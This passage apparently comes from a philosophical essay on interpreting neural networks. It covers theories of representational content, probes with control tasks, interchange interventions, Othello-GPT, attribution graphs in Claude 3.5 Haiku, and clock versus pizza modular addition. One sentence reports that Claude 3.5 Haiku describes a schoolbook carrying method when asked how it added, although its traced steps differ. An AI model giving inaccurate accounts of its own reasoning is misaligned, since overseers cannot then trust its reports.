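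Nicholas Shea's theory is a combination of this kind. He starts with a task that the system performs reliably, and requires that some process, such as evolution, learning or design, explain why the system came to perform it. An internal state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, or shares its structure, and the system exploits that relation to perform the task. Where several conditions are correlated, Shea prefers the one that explains the success most directly. He accepts that Swampman would start without settled contents, but thinks it would acquire them as it learned from its successes and failures.

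If we apply this to the classifier, its output and its inner features probably have different contents. If the task is to name the animal, the answer "wolf" succeeds when there is a wolf. Its relation to wolves explains that success directly, while its relation to snow explains it only if we add that the wolves were standing in snow. The answer's content is therefore "wolf", and it is wrong about the husky in snow. But to explain how the classifier reaches its answer, we have to mention features that respond to pale patches near the bottom of the picture. Their content is something like "pale here". When the husky stands in snow, these features are right, and the mistake occurs in the step from the background to the animal.

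This result is useful because it matches what an engineer would say about the fault and allows a network to have sub-tasks with their own targets. It also explains the ten answers the students saw, where the classifier was right eight times because the background matched the animal and wrong twice because it didn't.

It depends, however, on whether we have described the task correctly. If the task is only to reproduce the labels of the 20 training photographs, a new picture of a husky in snow lies outside it, and it is unclear what would count as success. If the task is to tell wolves from huskies wherever they are, the classifier can hardly do it. In a test where half the wolves and half the huskies stood in snow, it would be right about half the time, no better than chance, so its contents would have little success to explain. Shea's theory works best for systems that are good at a task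 we can state clearly, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

Baker and colleagues describe an easier case. The fusiform face area, a region of the brain, responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electric sockets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, the region represents "face or face-like object" and makes no mistakes. If we add that the animal needs to identify other members of its species, the response to a socket is an error. This task seems well chosen, because recognising its companions benefits an animal whether or not anyone has described the task.

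Poldrack uses an earlier version of Shea's approach to argue that image networks have representations. He thinks the best explanation for their ability to name objects in new photographs is that their layers pick out increasingly complex features and so reflect the structure of the visible world. He adds that a network trained only to recognise objects can also predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. This is good evidence that the hidden layers represent something, but weaker evidence about what any particular layer represents. The snow classifier also dealt consistently with new photographs by using a real feature of the visible world, but that feature was not the one the labels named.

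### What designers can build in

None of these theories of content requires an interpreter. But Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, gives people a central role because he asks when scientists can use a network as a representation to reason about the world. He draws on a list by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord of what a scientific community needs before it can reason from a model this way. The community must be able to derive conclusions from the model, interpret the model's parts using what it knows about the target, and check that the model, interpreted this way, is relevant to the question. It must also justify its measurements and know of no facts that undermine the conclusion.

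Kieval thinks that people who apply generic networks can often do most of this. They choose their data and inputs carefully and can read predictions straight off the output, but they generally don't interpret the model's parts. Users of the wolf classifier don't need to know what its 300th weight stands for, and it may not stand for anything. Kieval also thinks that methods for looking inside a trained network don't fully make up for this. They may show that the network uses some piece of information, but that explains the network, and scientists may still have nothing they can use to reason about the target.

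If representation requires interpreting the parts, a large class of successful scientific tools doesn't represent anything. But dropping that requirement brings back the worry that representation becomes trivial, so Kieval finds neither option attractive.

A defender of naturalistic theories can accept much of this argument. Later layers might use a hidden layer as a representation of a pale background, even if a zoologist could learn nothing about wolves from that layer. Kieval himself writes that the network, not the human inquirer, uses the network's learned representations. So generic networks could fall short as *scientific* representations, as he claims, and still have internal representations of their own. The naturalistic theories do contradict Boge's claim that, without an interpreter, talk of a network's internal representations is only metaphor.

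Kieval's solution is to look at how designers build their knowledge of the target into a network. For example, AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, includes a constraint that pushes its estimated distances to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". The designers limit what the network can learn, which gives them some reason to think that what it did learn concerns the target, even though they don't interpret the finished network part by part.

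The snow classifier had no such limits. Designers who wanted it to judge the animal could have added a first stage that finds the animal's outline and blanks out everything outside it. With the same 20 photographs, the classifier would then have had to use something about the animal. The designers could have known this before they saw how well it did, so their reason for assigning it that target wouldn't depend on its accuracy.

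Such constraints narrow down the possible targets but don't always leave just one. For example, separation along a protein's chain obeys the same three-point rule as distance in space, so that rule can't distinguish them. Similarly, with the background gone, the husky classifier might use the shape of the ears, or it might use the collars that several of the huskies were wearing. To find out which it used, somebody would have to change one, leave the other alone and see whether its answer changed. Kieval accepts that the exact content of the internal representations remains inaccessible and that the support from a good design can be overturned.

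## How a sub-task is shown to be carried out inside a network

Researchers can change one thing inside a network and leave the rest alone, just as they could with the huskies' ears and collars. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because a program can record every activation and overwrite any of them partway through a calculation.

A researcher might propose that a next-word predictor works out whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural before it chooses the verb. She could first check whether the subject's number can be read from the activations. A harder test is to change the activations so that they encode "plural" instead of "singular", and see whether the predicted verb changes from "walks" to "walk". The hardest is to check that the later layers use the number as the proposal requires. If they do, the same change should work for other subjects and verbs without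 affecting anything that doesn't depend on number, such as whether the sentence is about walking or swimming.

Being able to read the subject's number (singular or plural) from the network's internal state proves little, since it may be readable only because the state still contains the subject, as the printed sentence does. Changing the verb by altering that state is much better evidence, but the alteration might have the right effect for the wrong reason. For example, it might erase the subject, and the network might then produce "walk" only because it is the more common word.

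### Reading a quantity with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They run the network on inputs for which they know the quantity's value, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe to predict the value from those activations. The network's weights stay the same. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own.

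A nonlinear probe can do well by solving the problem itself. In the exclusive-or task, the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No linear probe can get the answer from the two inputs, but a probe with two hidden units can, because it could be a copy of network A or network B. If we attached it to the bare inputs, it would be right every time, even though nothing had processed them yet. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer keeps all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

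Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the *control task*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word in a text one of 45 parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 and trained probes to predict the random tags. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs, and would keep it wherever it appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

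| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (% right) | Random tags (% right) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by a very small margin, but it predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is almost as accurate and much less able to memorise, so its accuracy is better evidence that ELMo makes parts of speech easy to read.

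Selectivity can also change our view of where a network holds information. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because it can more easily tell which word is which there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The control task always gives the word "love" the same tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task unlike natural language, and the best model for it only memorises. The paper proposes a different baseline, the control function. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) replies that the two methods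 have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and reports that the methods largely agreed in experiments. The dispute therefore probably makes little difference to which probe a researcher should choose.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, treats high selectivity as evidence that the network encodes the property. Even if that is right, the network may not use what it encodes.

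### Swapping activations between inputs

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity. Causal abstraction is a systematic method for doing this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the method with the hierarchical equality task, a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates and pigeons haven't shown that they can.

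An obvious way to solve the task is to decide separately whether each pair matches, then compare the results. To test whether a network does this, a researcher first writes the steps as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one. The inputs are A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄. The variable B₁ records whether A₁ and A₂ are the same, and B₂ records whether A₃ and A₄ are the same. The output C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

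Next she matches these variables to parts of the network. The paper does this for a small hand-built network, which is easier to follow if we simplify it so that every object is coded as 0 or 1. Four hidden units compare the inputs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

These are two copies of the hidden layer in network B. If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise, one of them is 1. So she matches B₁ to h₁ and h₂ together, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄ together. The rest of the network finds the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and answers "yes" if it is zero.

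She then runs the network on one input, records the values of h₁ and h₂, and substitutes these values into a run on a different input. This is called an *interchange intervention*. In the last row of the table below, h₁ and h₂ have their values from the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and everything else comes from the input 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
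| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | same | different | no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | different | same | no |
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 with h₁ and h₂ pasted in | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different | yes |

The answer to both inputs is "no", but the mixed run gives "yes". The small causal model gives the same result if we set B₁ to "different" and leave B₂ alone. If the network and the small model give the same result for every pair of inputs and every variable, the small model is an abstraction of the network, and we can reasonably conclude that the network carries out the proposed steps.

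The test can fail even when a probe succeeds. The paper describes a second circuit that computes whether the first pair matches but calculates the final answer separately from all four inputs. A probe could read the first result perfectly, but pasting in a different value would leave the answer at "no" because nothing later in the circuit uses that value.

Sub-tasks are harder to find in trained networks than in hand-built ones. Atticus Geiger and his colleagues studied a network that had learned the hierarchical equality task by ordinary training. They couldn't find any group of hidden units that matched B₁ or B₂, but they did find a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing them with new coordinates.

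Suppose two units have activations a and b, the sum a + b carries the result for the first pair, and the difference a − b carries something unrelated. Pasting in either unit alone would change both the sum and the difference, but we can paste in just the sum from the other run. If a is 3 and b is 1, and the sum in the other run is 6, we set a to 4 and b to 2. This changes the sum to 6 and keeps the difference at 2.

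There are countless possible rotations, so researchers usually train a program to search for one that works. As with strong probes, the search may find a match that holds only for the inputs it used. A good check is to test the match on new inputs. If the network really compares two judgements of sameness, it might also handle pairs of arrows that point up or down, and the same swap should work on them. The paper cites evidence that locating variables in this way helps to predict how a network will behave on variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in Turkish lira. Researchers also need to limit how complicated the translation between network and steps can be, because a sufficiently complicated one can match almost any network to any set of steps.

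An imperfect match raises the "horse or cow at night" problem again. If a network treats one particular unequal pair as equal, we could write a causal model that includes that exception, and under that model the network makes no mistake. The paper suggests that we may prefer the model without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well, because it is simpler and perhaps more useful for prediction.

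### A network that learned a board game

In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its final task was to predict the next move. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, which did not indicate, for example, that A4 is next to B4. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board.

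After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. It hadn't memorised the games. The researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, so working out the current board is an obvious candidate for a sub-task. The researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have made little difference. But a nonlinear probe on the seventh layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares.

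That probe might itself have computed the board from traces of the moves. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the random network, where it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. So the trained network must have done much of the computation.

They then tested whether the network used the board. In each of 2,000 cases, they took an unfinished game and chose one square to change, for instance from white to black. They adjusted the network's activations in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, until the probe's output matched the new board. They had to repeat this in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise recompute the old board from unchanged activations.

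If the changed board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. For 1,000 positions that legal play could produce, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

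The impossible positions are especially good evidence, because the network can't have learned the right moves for them from its training games. An adjustment that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the right list of moves. The researchers also changed the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a particular prediction. These were nearly always the squares that made the move legal, as we would expect if the later layers were applying the rules to the board.

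The original probes nonetheless gave a misleading picture of how the network codes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it codes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for these categories are 90.8 per cent accurate in the first layer, rising to 99.5 per cent in the sixth. Interventions also became simpler. Researchers could change a square by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations, and the network would predict moves that were legal on the new board.

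The exclusive-or task explains why the linear probes for black and white had failed. A disc is black if exactly one of two things is true: it belongs to the player whose turn it is, or it is White's turn. Combining two facts in this way takes a hidden layer, which a linear probe lacks. The nonlinear probe of 2022 was therefore computing the exclusive-or itself, after the network had done the harder part of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear, but only the relation between that representation and the disc colours was nonlinear.

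A probe can detect only the quantity its designer chose, and here that choice also affects accuracy. Someone who took the "mine" signal to mean "black" would find it right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. She might conclude that the network lost track of the board on every other move, when she had picked the wrong target.

None of these experiments shows how the network works out the board. Some researchers have since argued that it uses many local rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, the opponent had B4 and the player already had C4, then B4 is flipped. Enough rules like this would produce nearly the same board as the general procedure, so probing the finished board couldn't show which one the network uses. Othello-GPT may therefore work out the board without using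 the general rules of Othello. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to write each as a causal model and intervene on the steps that lead to the board.

A network may also carry out a sub-task only in part. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on roughly 112,000 games from human championships. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and even the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. This network seems to represent the board less accurately, although some of the errors may come from the probe. The two networks' tasks also differed slightly, because one predicted the moves of champions trying to win and the other predicted random moves.

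### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Researchers could guess that the board mattered in Othello because they knew the rules. The sub-tasks of a large language model are harder to guess. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. One example was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

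To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might reach the same output that way, or it might have been trained on so many similar sentences that it goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. For a given sentence, the researchers can trace which features contributed to which others and to the answer, producing a diagram they call an attribution graph. They then group the features by hand under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

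In the graph for this sentence, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. Separately, the "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin". But the graph also connects "Dallas" directly to a group of features that promote the word "Austin", without going through "Texas".

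The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model's leading answers became Albany and Sacramento, at 34 and 33 per cent probability. Suppressing "capital" instead made "say a capital" less active and hardly changed "Texas". These experiments check whether the steps are connected as the graph predicts, as well as whether the answer changes. The researchers caution that their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give the most weight to effects on the answer.

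They also swapped the state. They ran the model on a similar sentence about Oakland and found the features for "California". Then, in the sentence about Dallas, they suppressed the features for "Texas" and switched on those for "California". They did the same with several other places. Without any intervention, the model had given "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent.

| Place put in place of Texas | Multiple of the new features' normal strength | Leading answer | Probability |
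|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to explain unless later steps take a place from the activations and look up its capital. The sentence still contained the word "Dallas", and the training data probably had no sentence that led from Dallas to Constantinople. The three places outside the United States required a much stronger change to the activations, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places may fit less naturally into a process that was handling a state.

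The direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was presumably still there during the swaps, but the new state outweighed it. The swaps don't tell us how much the direct route normally contributes. The researchers set the "Texas" features to a negative multiple of their usual values instead of just switching them off, which probably pushed the model away from Texan answers, including "Austin". To compare the two routes fairly, we would need to know what happens when the "Texas" features are just switched off and, separately, when only the direct connection is removed.

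Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the shortcut and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The swaps support the claim that the model combines facts, but the graph suggests that it may also use a memorised association.

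*ADAG* (2026), which groups and labels features automatically, reports results for a similar question about Dallas, one group at a time. For most groups, the probability of "Austin" is between 88 and 97 per cent. For a group labeled "Dallas Texas", it is only 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1 and "Atlanta" at 11.8. That group clearly matters to the answer, but its label combines the city and the state, so the result can't show whether the model goes from one to the other or uses them side by side.

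Mixtures of this kind seem to be common. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several routes for almost every sentence they studied. When it named the sport that Michael Jordan plays, for example, one route led from features for Jordan to "basketball", while another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. So there may be no simple answer to whether a network carries out a given sub-task. It could carry out the sub-task for some inputs and use a shortcut for others, or do both at once, with the two competing.

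The model splits addition into sub-tasks that few people would have guessed. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the sum by one route and works out the last digit by another, then combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A researcher who expected that method might have trained a probe to look for the carried 1, and she would have learned nothing about the rough estimate even if the probe had scored well.

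Attribution graphs avoid some of this difficulty because researchers don't have to choose a quantity before they start. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method. But the features' labels still depend on people's judgement. One of the features grouped under "Texas" responds mainly to Texan law and government, which has little to do with where Dallas is. Lindsey and Gurnee's team say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

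## When different sub-tasks produce the same answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild both get 95 when they add 36 and 59, but they use different steps. They compute the same *function*, a rule that pairs each input with an output, by different *procedures*. A complete table of sums would specify the function but none of the steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction by defining a task as a function and an algorithm as a hypothesis about how to compute it, with intermediate variables between the inputs and the output. Sub-tasks are part of the procedure, so networks A and B can compute the same function through different sub-tasks.

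Addition on a clock face is a good case to study because researchers have trained many networks to do it and analyzed how some of them work internally. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 12. Twelve o'clock counts as 0.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

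One procedure, the "clock", adds angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, measured clockwise from the top, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

A network would do this with coordinates. If a number is at angle x on a circle of radius 1, its point is cos x above the centre and sin x to the right of it. Two identities then give the point for the sum:

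cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The point for 9 is (0, −1) and the point for 5 is (−0.866, 0.5). The identities combine these into (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60 degrees. To use the identities, the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other.

The other procedure, the "pizza", averages the two points. The average of (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5) is (−0.433, −0.25), which is at 210 degrees, the direction of 7 o'clock, and 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, so the answer is 2 again.

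Averaging requires no multiplication of one number by the other. Doubling the angle sounds harder, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, show that a network can do it approximately with absolute values. Ordinary hidden units can supply these, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). If the average is (u, v), one version of the calculation produces the point

(|u| − |v|, (|u + v| − |u − v|)/√2)

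For 9 + 5 this is (0.183, 0.354), which is at an angle of about 63 degrees, so the nearest hour is still 2. The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined used a similar but more complicated formula.

The table compares the two procedures on five sums that all equal 2.

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the average | Pizza: distance of the average from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
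| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 420° = 60° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 9 + 5 | 420° = 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 420° = 60° | none | 0 |

The averages lie on a single line through the centre, and doubling their angle gives 60 degrees whichever side of the centre they are on. The exception is 10 + 4, because those numbers are opposite each other and their average is the centre, which has no direction. The average of 9 and 3 is also the centre, although 9 + 3 has a different answer, 0. A pizza with only one circle therefore can't distinguish these sums, but the clock can.

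### What trained networks do

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate symbol with nothing to indicate its size. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the rest right too.

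The network had arranged the numbers in circles, five of which mattered. Consecutive numbers were 14/113 of a turn apart on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart on the others. On each circle, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and it then adds up each answer's scores. A wrong answer may be close to the sum on one circle, but it will be far away on another, so the right answer gets the highest total.

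A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this formula, the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, and removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. These results are very good evidence that the network uses the circles. The researchers also concluded that it combines the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, as the clock does.

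However, the pizza algorithm produces almost the same scores as the clock. It multiplies the clock's score by the distance of the average from the centre, so a good fit to the clock's formula doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm.

To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which combines information from different parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. These weights let a network multiply one number's coordinates by another's. The other kind used constant weights. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

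The researchers then slightly changed the network's coding of each input number in turn and compared the effects on the scores. A pizza starts by adding the two points, so moving either one should have the same effect. They also checked whether the right answer's score depended on the gap between the two numbers, as it should in a pizza, where the average of two distant points lies near the centre. Finally, they removed all but a few of the circles.

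| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing each number | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence of the score from the gap (0 = fully dependent, 1 = independent) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, the constant-attention network was right 32.8 per cent of the time, and it was always wrong when the numbers differed by certain amounts. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, the clock formula might have looked like a reasonable match.

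The researchers could move networks from one result to the other by gradually increasing the strength of attention. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to combine the two procedures. Many had no clear circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones met the researchers' strict standard for a circular arrangement. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. A looser standard would reduce the disagreement, but it still seems unwise to assume that a new network will use circles. Circles do appear in quite different designs, though. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained to produce pictures of the answers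 also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### One algorithm or two

A third way to add 9 and 5 on a clock face uses remainders. Dividing 9 and 5 by 3 leaves remainders of 0 and 2, so their sum must leave 2. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, so their sum must also leave 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the answer. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that this method gives a single answer, provided the divisors multiply to the modulus (here, 12) and have no common factor.

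The Chinese remainder theorem can't break addition modulo 59 into smaller moduli, because 59 is prime. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. Each hidden unit picks out a stretch of one circle that contains the answer, rather than an exact remainder. The stretch also contains many wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so the right answer stands out when the network combines the circles. The number of circles needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain feedforward networks.

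McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a maze by trying everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Programmers can track the places still to visit in different ways, and the resulting machine code may look very different, but every version is still breadth-first search. In the same sense, the clock and the pizza would be two versions of one algorithm.

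The evidence covers networks with one to four layers. The researchers replaced the hidden units' calculations with simple fitted waves, and the networks kept their accuracy under a wide range of training conditions. The later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact remainders.

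Some of this unity comes from the definitions, though. A unit that follows a wave will be active on some stretch of its circle, and the paper defines "approximate coset" broadly enough to cover any such stretch. So if the units follow waves, they pick out approximate cosets by definition. The experiments mainly support the claims about the waves and about how many frequencies a network needs.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two procedures differ in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each, they examined the combined inputs to all the first-layer hidden units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averages do. If the network had already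 added the angles, the points would have formed a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

That would mean the "clock" network also averages. We would still need to explain why the two networks gave such different results in the earlier tests. Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores behaved, while the disc appears earlier, at the input to the hidden layer. Two networks could start with the same average but differ in how well they later correct for its distance from the centre. I think this is the most likely way to reconcile the results, but it would make "clock" a poor name for the first step.

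A network's sub-task depends to some extent on how much detail we use to describe it. "Narrow down the answer on several circles" and "average two points, then double the angle" can both be true of the same network, just as "she took the train" and "she took the 9.15 from platform 2" can both be true of the same journey. But "the network averages" and "the network multiplies" are equally detailed descriptions, and at most one of them is right for a given step.

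The finer description matters for judging accuracy. The average of 9 and 5 points to 210 degrees, which is exactly right if the target is the midpoint of the two numbers but wrong by 150 degrees if the target is the position of their sum. The general description as narrowing down the answer fits both procedures, so we can't use it to choose the target.

### Counting the explanations that fit

The clock and the pizza differ in ways that researchers can test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests always leave only one explanation. They called an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

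They trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the exclusive-or task. They considered only explanations built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and searched for them in two ways.

In one search, the researchers started with the network, tried deleting every possible combination of its parts, and kept the smaller networks, or circuits, that still gave perfect answers. Then they looked for logic gates that matched the remaining units' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

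Network A shows how one unit can match several gates. Its first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR (at least one input is 1) if we treat 1 and 2 as "on", but AND (both inputs are 1) if we treat only 2 as "on".

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that passed the interchange test, which swaps activations between runs. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

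As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about sub-tasks in some ways. Many of the 159 fits are the same algorithm in a different place. A circuit that gives perfect answers with the rest of the network deleted may not be the part the intact network relies on. And exclusive-or has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get wrong. But two algorithms passed the stricter interchange test in one network, so passing it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

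It is hard to know how far this applies to large networks, where nobody can list every possibility. In one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the final layers alone. Each would extend to a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit. They reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks should explain why.

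### When any algorithm fits

The interchange test depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such as the rotation that worked for the hierarchical equality task. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task would then match any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

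1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends, as with all finite strings of text.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gets the task right.

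The result holds because a complicated enough mapping can work like a look-up table if each input leaves its own pattern of activations. The mapping can identify the input from its pattern and assign the values that the algorithm's variables would have had for that input. After a swap, the mapping has to turn the changed values back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network.

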